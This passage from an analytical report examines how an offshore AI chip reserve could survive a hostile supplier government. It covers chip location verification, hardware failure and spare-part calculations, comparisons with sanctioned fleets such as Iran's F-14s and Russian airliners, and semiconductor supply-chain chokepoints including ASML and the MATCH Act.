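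Supporters of location verification point to the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024, which is more chips than the whole reference reserve. Supporters also argue that tracking would allow more exports, because a government that cannot tell where chips go has to restrict sales to entire regions. For lawful buyers in countries like Malaysia, this is a strong argument, because they might otherwise wait months for a licence.

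The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody has run location checks on millions of chips whose owners might not want to cooperate.

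Some critics object to the deadline because changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. Transformer reports two replies: the necessary key is already in Nvidia's chips, and the work could take as little as six months, by one estimate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill could impose new compliance costs on Nvidia. The estimates for landmark servers suggest these costs would be small compared with its revenue.

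The objection about trust is harder to answer. Foreign buyers may not want American chips that report their location to an American company, and some may choose Huawei instead. The Action Fund points out that location software would not reveal what a chip is computing, and that companies already collect more sensitive data about their customers' machines. That is a reasonable answer for an ordinary data center, but the owner of an offshore reserve would worry that a chip company under the entrencher's control might pass on whatever it knew.

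### What has to follow the location check

An accelerator that fails a location check keeps computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a chip with location verification software would work exactly as before even if someone moved it to another country. Avellar and Grunewald say that their methods detect violations and that enforcement has to come separately. A hostile supplier government would therefore need another way to shut down compute held abroad.

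| Second lever | What the location check adds | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing support | Shows which chips the owner has and where | They keep running but get no new fixes |
| Listing the owner | Provides evidence, or a refusal to cooperate, that can justify the listing | They keep running, while deliveries stop |
| Letting a licence lapse | Can serve as a condition for renewal | They stop when the licence expires, if they need one |
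| Pressing the host | Shows which government to press | Depends on whether the host gives in |
| Attacking the site | Confirms that chips at a known site are active | They stop if the attack succeeds |

Of these entries, only the licence would turn a location check into something close to remote disablement. If the authorizer of the 90-day licences described earlier renewed them only for chips that had recently proved their location, a reserve that stopped responding to checks would lose the use of all its chips within 90 days, even though the location software itself could not stop any of them. No H100 is known to need such a licence, so the risk applies to future chips and to contracts not yet signed.

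Timing measurements would do little to help an attacker locate a site. A circle with a radius of 79 km covers almost 20,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Slovenia, so even the best measurement by Alpay and Alpay would not identify a building. An attacker would get a large site's exact position from satellite images, its planning permission or the press.

Timing would be more useful against a reserve that the host had split among many sites. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, 500 accelerators need about 750 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building without conspicuous outdoor cooling. Twenty such rooms would hold 10,000 chips, a tenth of the reserve and enough to run finished models for many users. If those chips answered location checks, the entrencher would learn how many there were and roughly which towns they were in. It could then press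 the host to close the rooms or send inspectors. A host that plans to disperse its chips should therefore settle, before buying them, whether they will have to report their location.

Pressuring the host may also be the fastest option when the chips themselves can't be stopped. Malaysia backed the November rule within two days but lacked records of who was importing Nvidia chips. Location reports would fill that gap, and an entrencher could use them to give a cooperative host a list of sites to close. A host that had already decided to protect the reserve would learn nothing new from the list and could ignore it.

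### What silence would signal

If a chip doesn't reply, it may have failed or lost its connection, or someone may have switched it off, moved it or removed the reporting software. The verifier can't tell which from the missing reply alone. Suppose 300 of the reserve's accelerators are normally off for repair (an invented number). Another 50 missing replies would then tell the verifier very little. If all 100,000 stopped replying on the same afternoon, a network failure might explain it, but if they were still not replying after a few days, the supplier government would probably conclude that the host had disconnected them deliberately.

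That conclusion could be dangerous for the host. Disconnecting is a sensible precaution against a harmful command, but an entrencher would also learn from it that the host expects a cut-off, perhaps before the entrencher has decided on one. The supplier could stop sales to the host, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. BIS might also presume a forbidden use when location reports are missing, as it does under the November rule when customer information is missing.

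Silence also might not hide whether the reserve was working, because its outdoor cooling gives off heat and employees of the power company may know how much electricity it uses. The supplier would mainly lose details such as the number of working chips and their workload.

The host can make missing location reports less alarming by making them routine. It could keep the reserve offline from the day it opens, except for the gateway servers that outside users reach, and prove its inventory through audits. Nothing would then have to change when the reserve's owner begins to fear a cut-off. The auditors could come from a country that both sides trust, and could count accelerators without recording who uses them. The supplier government would have to accept this arrangement while relations were still good, because it would be unlikely to agree later.

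An owner whose chips already report their location has a harder decision about when to stop. Replying to location checks protects future deliveries, but it also gives a current inventory of the chips to a government that may be trying to entrench its power. Once deliveries and support have ended, the host can disconnect the chips without losing any more supplies.

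## Calculate how long the hardware would last without spare parts

Once deliveries end, every permanent failure reduces a stock of hardware that can't be replenished. Large clusters report faults many times a day, but most don't destroy any hardware. Most of the stock might still be running after five years, but an assessor who counted every fault as a lost chip would expect it all to be gone within a few years.

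### Which faults use up parts

Restarting a program fixes many faults. An H100 may detect corrupt data in its memory and stop the program that was using it. The program can then restart on the same chip from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the work. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering faster from such stops, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% of those in a study of 256 GPUs.

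Staff can clear other faults by resetting the chip or rebooting the server, which also uses no parts. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, calls for a reset when the NVLink connection between chips has a fault, and a reboot when a GPU has dropped off its server's internal connection.

A local workshop can save an accelerator by replacing a failed fan, power supply, cable or circuit-board component, though each repair uses up a part. If the processor fails or its high-bandwidth memory wears out, the accelerator is permanently lost. The manufacturer packages the two together, so a technician cannot replace the memory alone, as they could in an ordinary computer.

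The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one or stop using the faulty area. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that such measures limited the damage from about 70% of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, though the study recorded only 32 of these errors.

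Even faults that need no spare parts interrupt work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job of that size fails every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, so the chips do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's new method restarts only the affected group of chips, which raises this to 80%. Without such software, a reserve that lost no accelerators could still handle very large training runs poorly, though it could run finished models with much less trouble.

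### What operators have measured

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. (*AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster failures, gives 466, which includes planned stops.) Meta blamed 148 of the 419 on faulty GPUs and 72 on their memory. At that rate, faults would affect 9% of the chips in a year. The permanent loss would be that high only if none of the affected chips ever worked again.

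Newer data from Salpekar and colleagues cover a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server holds eight GPUs, the number of these interruptions in a year would equal 3.3% of the number of GPUs. Meta had reduced faults in the processors themselves by fixing some common problems and isolating faulty GPUs more aggressively. Memory became the leading cause, with 155 interruptions.

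These two measurements match the 3% and 9% that planners might choose as illustrative rates. But the lower rate may be too low for larger clusters. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes, but Meta's cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes. If GPUs caused the same share of failures in Meta's cluster, the yearly rate would be about 9%.

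| Fleet | Period | GPU faults counted | Yearly rate per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 220 interruptions | 9% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | About 74 days, calculated from the daily rate | 214 interruptions | 3.3% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 55 days in 2025 | 10 faults | 13% |
| Delta, 848 A100s and A40s | 855 days | 6 chips with uncorrectable memory errors | 0.3% |
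| Titan, 19,319 older Nvidia GPUs | Nearly 7 years | 4,220 first failures | About 4%, if chips served five years on average |

The 13% figure is based on only ten faults in a new product. Eight were of types normally cleared by a reset or a program restart, and the other two called for a reboot. Delta's 0.3% is closer to a rate of permanent loss, because Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced those six chips. But it covers only memory faults, on chips in use about half the time or less. Newer chips may also fail more often. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

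According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentages refer to eight-chip servers and each failure involved one chip, 3–7.5% of chips would fail each year. Local repair skills matter because, after a cut-off, every failure that only the vendor could fix would become a permanent loss.

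Removing the 22.7–73% of failures that a restart cures reduces Meta's two rates to roughly somewhere between 0.9% and 7%. The restart percentages cover all job failures, not just GPU faults, and resets would cure some of the remaining failures. A host could therefore plan for a permanent loss of 3% a year and treat 9% as a pessimistic case. The reserve operator's records may contain a better number. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD chips, says Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" separately from training failures. An assessor should ask the operator for the same figure, broken down by part.

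### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

If the reserve permanently loses a fraction *λ* of its working chips each year, the number left after *t* years is:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(−*λt*)

Here *N*₀ is the starting number of chips, 100,000. At 3% a year, 86% of the chips remain after five years, and half remain after 23. At 9%, 64% remain after five years, and half remain after almost eight years.

With *S* spare accelerators, the host can replace every loss for *S*/(*λN*₀) years. At a 9% annual failure rate, 9,000 chips fail each year, so 10,000 spares last 1.1 years. The number of working chips then falls to about 70,500 over the remaining 3.9 years. Once the spares run out, the host has e^(*S*/*N*₀) times as many working chips as it would without them. A 10% stock of spares therefore leaves it with 10.5% more, whatever the failure rate.

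| Permanent loss a year | Chips left at year five without spares | How long 10,000 spares last | Chips left at year five with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,100 | 10 years | 100,000 |
| 3% | 86,100 | 3.3 years | 95,100 |
| 9% | 63,800 | 1.1 years | 70,500 |
| 30% | 22,300 | 4 months | 24,700 |

The last row assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year, taken from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. *GATE* bases this rate on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The rate looks far too high. It implies that 88% of the GPUs would fail within seven years, but *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counts first failures in only 22% of the older batch. The 2.8-year average covers only the GPUs that failed, so it understates how long a typical GPU lasts.

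The formula assumes that *λ* stays constant, and real chips may not behave that way. On Delta, most of the serious memory errors appeared during testing, before normal use began. Titan's memory failures came in two waves, which *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) suggests could have different causes. A host that runs its chips hard for some months before any cut-off can therefore find the weak ones while the maker will still replace them. Ageing works against the reserve later. If the loss began at 3% and rose by two percentage points each year, 70% of the chips would remain after five years instead of 86%. (Surviving chips would also fall behind newer clusters, much faster than they wear out.)

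### Links, power supplies and pumps

Accelerators are the most expensive parts to lose, but a server also needs a network connection, electricity and cooling. Optical links, which carry data between servers as light, fail often enough to worry anyone running a single large job. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

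That five-year lifetime is hypothetical, though, and would mean replacing about 20,000 links a year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate at Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their cabinet switches fail each month. At that rate, with one link per accelerator, the reserve would have 57 failures a month, or about 3,400 in five years. The host could store enough cables and transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light) to cover all of them, even if every failure destroyed a part.

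Power supplies and cooling rarely stop a training run. Meta blamed power supplies for three of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions, and system cooling for two of the 678 in its later job. These counts probably understate how many units fail, because servers have spare ones built in. Nvidia's own H100 server has six power supplies and can run on four. The reserve would start with 75,000 power supplies, and 25,000 could fail before any server had to stay off, if staff moved working units between servers as needed. At an assumed loss of 5% a year, that would take about eight years.

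A small part can do much more damage when a whole cabinet depends on it. Suppose the host uses liquid cooling, and each cabinet's pumps need a controller board that only the vendor makes. If 5% of the boards fail each year (an invented rate), 22% will have failed after five years. About 690 of the 3,100 cabinets would then have no cooling, and their 22,000 accelerators would sit idle even if they all still worked. Moving the servers would help only if other cabinets had space, power and cooling to spare.

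A stock of 775 boards would keep every cabinet running for those five years. The accelerators that would otherwise sit idle would be worth about $770 million at the reserve's average hardware cost. Duplicating the controller also works well. If each cabinet had two independent controllers and could run on either, both would fail in only 5% of cabinets. Alibaba does the same in its network, connecting each server to two cabinet switches so that it keeps its connection if either fails.

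### Taking parts from broken servers

Cannibalizing, or stripping broken machines to repair others, makes the biggest difference to a fleet of eight-chip servers. If nobody moved chips between servers, the share of servers with all eight working would be e^(−8*λt*). At a loss of 3% a year, only 30% of servers would be complete after five years, although 86% of the chips would still work. At 9%, fewer than 3% would be complete. An incomplete server can still do some work but is awkward to fit into a large job.

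The accelerators in these servers are separate modules on a shared board, so when one fails, technicians can move the seven good ones to other servers. At a 3% failure rate, the whole reserve loses about eight accelerators a day, which a small team could handle. The number of complete servers then depends on the scarcest part.

For example, suppose 5% of mainboards also fail beyond repair each year (again an invented rate). After five years, the host would have enough boards for 78% of its 12,500 servers and enough accelerators for 86%. It could assemble about 9,700 complete servers, compared with 2,900 if it had never moved parts between servers. Some accelerators would be left over, so buying more would add nothing until the host had more boards. A stock of 1,250 spare mainboards would raise the total to about 10,800 servers and bring another 8,200 accelerators into use.

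A few bad machines often cause many of the problems. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. On Delta, one GPU produced 99% of one type of memory error. Retiring such machines early removes little capacity and provides parts for the rest.

### Running the chips more gently

Heat shortens a chip's life. *SSH-Net* found that GPUs in the top section of each Titan cabinet tended to fail sooner than those in the bottom section, where the cooling air entered. A host can lower temperatures by limiting each accelerator's power, though this makes it somewhat slower. The host should also avoid switching servers on and off too often, because repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contacts between a GPU and its board.

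Running chips more slowly to make them last longer doesn't always produce more computing. Suppose a power limit halved the yearly loss from 9% to 4.5% but made each chip 20% slower. After five years, 80% of the chips would remain instead of 64%, but their combined speed would be the same as that of the smaller group running at full speed. Over the five years, the slower chips would have produced 11% less computing. The limit would help only after that, or if the users wanted to save capacity for an emergency. There is no reason to slow down the chips in a reserve that has to last ninety days.

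### Nvidia chips repaired in China

Accelerators are already running in China without official support, because Nvidia cannot legally repair restricted chips such as the H100 there or supply parts for them. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen small firms that repair them, mainly H100s and A100s. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers. Another says it can repair 200 a month.

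The work includes replacing fans, diagnosing circuit boards and repairing memory faults. The larger firm charges 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per chip, a small fraction of the price of a new one. At a fault rate of 9%, the reserve would need 750 repairs a month, slightly more than these two firms claim to handle together. At 3%, it would need 250. If the workshop repaired half of the faulty chips, the reserve would have 80,000 chips instead of 64,000 after five years at the 9% fault rate.

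Nobody has published the firms' success rate, so half is only a guess. Nvidia calls using restricted chips without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but it has a commercial interest in that view, and the firms' customers evidently disagree. The firms' sources, who also have an interest, say an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a much higher fault rate than Meta's. The implied rate may be higher because some of the chips in China have run around the clock for years, and because repair shops see only the chips that break.

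This is the closest of the three comparisons, because the chips are the same. The main difference is that a firm in Shenzhen can draw on one of the world's largest electronics industries, including technicians who have repaired Nvidia's gaming cards for 15 years. A host without such an industry would have to buy equipment and train people on real faults before the cut-off.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s and lost American support after the 1979 revolution. Many technicians left with the Americans, and the new government jailed some of those who stayed. According to Air & Space's *Persian Cats*, most of the 77 surviving aircraft were out of service by 1980. After Iraq attacked that year, Iran tried to keep about 60 operational, but the number fell to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. American estimates were lower, at 15 to 20.

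Going from 60 aircraft to 25 in six years is a decline of about 15% a year. Few of the missing aircraft had been destroyed, since The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) reports that 68 survived the war. Air & Space attributes the decline to heavy flying and a shortage of qualified maintenance staff, and says that, contrary to common belief, spare parts were not the cause. However, Iran had to stop using the F-14's long-range missiles in 1986 because it had run out of a single part, their thermal batteries.

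Over the long run, the fleet shrank much more slowly. About 24 F-14s were still in service in 2019, an average decline of 3% a year since 1979. StrategyPage's *The Iranian Air Force Abides* (2015) mentions one that Iran returned to service after 14 years on the ground. Iran stripped some aircraft to repair others, and it also got parts from outside. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* lists secret American sales during the Iran-Contra affair, sales by independent arms dealers, and surplus parts that dealers bought from the US government.

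The F-14's rate of decline is a poor guide to how quickly accelerators would fail. Flight and combat strain an aircraft, and it needs constant inspection to remain safe, whereas staff can run an accelerator until it fails. But a data center could lose its technicians, as the F-14 fleet did. If a vendor's engineers went home on the day of the cut-off, a vendor-managed reserve might have plenty of parts but nobody who could fit them.

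### Russia's Western airliners

Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft in use when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. About 70% of them were foreign-made, and these carried 95% of the traffic, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Western governments banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia. Leasing companies recovered 77 jets, and Russia kept the rest of the leased fleet.

CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) reports a June 2026 count by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's eleven largest airlines, or 19.3%, were out of service. The normal summer level is about 10%. If the share able to fly fell from 90% to 81% over slightly more than four years, the loss was about 2.5% a year. This estimate leaves out any aircraft the airlines had already scrapped or removed from their fleets.

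Earlier predictions were much worse. RBC-Ukraine quoted intelligence estimates that the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026. Russian airlines avoided this partly by stripping some aircraft for parts to keep others flying. Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation* notes that they had reportedly begun doing so by July 2022. Aeroflot, the state airline, has taken over cargo aircraft solely for their parts, in a deal worth about $130 million.

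The airlines also bought parts through other countries. JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*, citing customs records compiled by Trade Data Monitor, reports at least $961 million in aircraft parts shipments from China between March 2022 and February 2026, more than four times the pre-war level. The Russian figures therefore reflect an embargo that was partly evaded. The host of an offshore reserve might also get parts despite an embargo, because millions of Nvidia chips are in use worldwide and owners resell them, but it can't count on this.

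These sources may be shrinking. Blick's *A court de pièces détachées, l'aviation russe bat de l'aile* reports that both third-country supplies and donor aircraft are becoming scarcer. In October 2026 Moscow proposed leasing aircraft from Vietnam, with crews and maintenance. According to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026), these would be Airbus or Boeing jets, so the Vietnamese airlines could face sanctions.

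Individual airlines also differed widely from the average. The Aeroflot group had only 11% of its aircraft out of service, close to normal, compared with nearly 30% for the other airlines, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). The charter airline Azur Air could fly only six of its 23 aircraft after inspectors found serious engine problems. S7, the largest private airline, had parked 33 of its 104 jets, largely because the Pratt & Whitney engines on its Airbus A320neos need overhauls that only foreign workshops perform.

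Airliners and data center servers both form large civilian fleets of standard machines that can share parts, and a government can decide who gets those parts first. But an aircraft with one doubtful engine has to stay on the ground, while a server with one failed accelerator can keep working on the other seven. S7's experience shows the risk of buying the newest equipment without checking who can service it. A host choosing between air-cooled H100 servers and the latest liquid-cooled cabinets should ask which repairs its own workshop has already done on each, and which have always gone back to the maker.

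## Work out whether new chips could be obtained or made

Repairs slow the loss of accelerators but don't add new ones. If 3% failed permanently each year, the reserve would need about 3,000 new accelerators annually to stay the same size, and far more to keep up with clusters elsewhere.

Making 3,000 chips to replace a year's losses would take up very little of a factory's time. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters, so about 63 fit on a standard 30 cm wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips. If four-fifths of them work, each wafer yields 50, so 60 wafers would replace a year's losses and 2,000 would supply processors for the whole reserve. In a factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month, 60 wafers would use about two hours of capacity and 2,000 would use three days. The host would struggle to find someone willing and allowed to sell, because very few companies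 can do each step of the work.

### From design software to server

Engineers lay out an accelerator's billions of transistors with specialized design software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then spends about three months building the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Meanwhile, a memory company stacks memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant mounts the processor and several memory stacks on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. Finally, a server maker fits eight of the finished modules into a machine.

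| Step | Main companies | Approximate share, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, run from the US) | Three-quarters of the world market |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All of it |
| Processor manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of foundry revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all, with SK Hynix above half |
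| Packaging | TSMC, with some work at ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) | TSMC packages most leading accelerators |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan), often in Mexico or the US | Taiwanese firms build most AI servers |

TSMC's 70% share covers chips of every kind, so it understates the company's share of accelerator production. A May 2024 Bloomberg article, republished by TechCentral, put Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips at around 90%. That share has probably fallen slightly since TSMC began production in Arizona.

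The United States has already used access to chip design software as leverage. In May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China, and it dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. Such an order would hurt a host that was trying to design its own chips, but it wouldn't affect a reserve built up by buying finished chips.

A new leading-edge factory takes about four years even for the most experienced company. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, began building in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older kinds of chips, took less than three years from the start of construction. Plants for high-bandwidth memory are no quicker to build. SK Hynix announced a packaging plant in Indiana in April 2024 and planned to start production in 2028. Rapidus may be a better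 guide for a host with no chip industry. The Japanese company was founded in 2022 with government money and technology from IBM, and it aimed for mass production in 2027. A host that started on the day of the cut-off would therefore probably produce no chips for at least five years, and it would still need machines from ASML.

### Why lithography is the narrowest point

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure is approximately

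*h* = *k* × *λ* / NA

Here *h* is half the distance between repeating lines, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. *k* depends on the process and is around 0.3 in good conditions. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer (nm) light with an NA of 1.35, which gives an *h* of 43 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33, which gives 12 nm.

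A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with small shifts. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the others, so costs rise and more chips fail.

EUV light is hard to make and direct. A laser hits tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors from the German company Zeiss instead of lenses. ASML builds the light source in San Diego, which helps give the United States a legal claim over a Dutch machine. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million, and ASML sold only 44 in 2024.

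Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government reportedly wanted the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

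### The reported shut-off at ASML

Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When Dutch officials met ASML about it, the company reassured them that it could shut the machines off remotely, according to two unnamed sources.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg. ASML also declined to comment to TNW, which considered it uncertain whether the company had this power (*Chip wars*, 2024). The claim is plausible because ASML's own software controls the machines, but no public test or document confirms it. In 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the company's factory inoperable because it relies on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts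 and software.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the shut-off is part of the servicing and updates that every EUV machine needs. A factory that feared a shut-off could cut ASML's connection and refuse updates, just as the reserve's owner can refuse new firmware, but the factory would gain much less time. Tin from the light source dirties the nearest mirror, other parts wear out, and the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spares, the sources said. They did not say how quickly. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves. That might gain them some weeks, but they cannot make the mirrors.

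All of this would stop the production of new chips but not the use of existing ones. The reserve's 100,000 accelerators would keep running even if every EUV machine in the world stopped. Deliveries would also continue for a while, because foundries could finish wafers that had already been through the EUV steps.

An entrencher would also have little reason to disable TSMC's machines, since they make its own chips too. To keep new chips from one reserve, it could order TSMC not to fill the host's orders. In the invasion scenario, by contrast, the American and Dutch governments would rather lose the factory than let China have it.

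### Fujian Jinhua and YMTC

Two Chinese memory makers have lost American support, with very different results. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, had built a factory costing more than $5 billion to make ordinary computer memory. It relied on the Taiwanese company UMC for its manufacturing process, which the American company Micron said the two companies had stolen. BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List on 29 October 2018, just as production was beginning.

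Engineers from American toolmakers left Jinhua's factory within days of the listing, and UMC suspended its work there. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Jinhua would halt production in March because it was running out of materials. An American judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing Micron's secrets in February 2024, more than five years after the listing and too late to save its original plans.

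YMTC, in Wuhan, makes the flash memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American equipment to advanced Chinese chip factories and barred Americans from supporting them without a licence. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew their engineers from YMTC, and BIS added the company to the Entity List that December. YMTC reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff and delayed a second factory. State investors then put in about $7 billion. By early 2025 the research firm TechInsights had found a YMTC chip with about 270 active layers of memory, close to the best from its foreign rivals.

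YMTC had been producing chips of its own design for several years, so its engineers already knew how to run most of the process, whereas Jinhua's process belonged largely to a partner that left. YMTC had also seen what happened to Jinhua and had time to stockpile parts and test Chinese tools. It makes flash memory, which gains capacity mainly by adding layers and can be made without EUV machines.

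The embargo on YMTC also had gaps, because foreign companies could still sell many tools that American ones could not. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, reports that a congressional investigation found five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers had raised their equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. YMTC's survival is good evidence that an experienced factory with state money can keep operating after its American engineers leave, but it is little evidence about whether a leading-edge foundry could do so if it lost ASML as well.

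### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to close these gaps with the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China and to stop servicing those already in important Chinese factories. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the main targets, and says the aim is to keep China from getting from these companies what American firms may not sell.

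The bill exists in several versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give allies 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of 60 days, and would expire after five years. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give them 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. If an ally doesn't act in time, both versions would have the Commerce Department impose American controls on machines from that ally's companies and require a licence for servicing. The Senate version adds a policy of refusing that licence.

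Under both versions, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines with any controlled American content. This would remove an obstacle from President Trump's first term, when the United States could not block an EUV machine bound for China because it had too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, the Dutch licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine, according to amuse on X. The House version would also have BIS send "is informed" letters to the heads of toolmakers in allied countries, so a Dutch chief executive could receive an order directly from Washington.

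The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the text of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026. The Korea Times reports that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill also contains the Act, and that administration officials have given technical feedback without endorsing the Act. In early December Congress still had to decide whether to keep it in the final defense bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The White House has reportedly asked for a narrower version covering only equipment for advanced chips.

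The Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries unacceptable. Its trade minister said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief warned a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. Critics also expect a ban to speed up Chinese toolmaking. Hindustan Times cites the broker Bernstein's estimate that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. It also quotes a lithography specialist who expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's staff in China and take the machines apart.

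A servicing ban would take longer to affect DUV machines than EUV machines. IO+ estimates, without giving a source, that Chinese factories' yields (the share of chips that work) would fall 12–18 months after ASML stops maintenance. This roughly matches the experience of YMTC, whose factory had time to adapt.

The Act would not apply to a foundry in Taiwan or a reserve in Norway, because the Senate text covers only four countries that another law lists (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). An entrencher would have to change that list to use the Act against a new target. But an American entrencher might not need the Act, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule already covers much foreign equipment and Commerce can rewrite its rules without Congress. The Act would affect an offshore reserve more immediately by reducing the supply of Chinese accelerators, which the host may want if it can't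 buy American ones.

### Having a foundry make the host's own design

A host might also try to replace Nvidia by designing an accelerator and paying TSMC to make it. American rules restrict this too. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025) required foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-center accelerators, which need a licence for export to many destinations. Its stated purpose is to help foundries comply with the export rules, including by catching customers who hide what a chip is for.

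A foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorized" and states that the chip's performance is below the controlled level. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the foundry can also overcome it by packaging the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries and confirming that the transistor count is within the limit, which is normally 30 billion. An H100 has 80 billion. An approved packaging company can give a similar confirmation.

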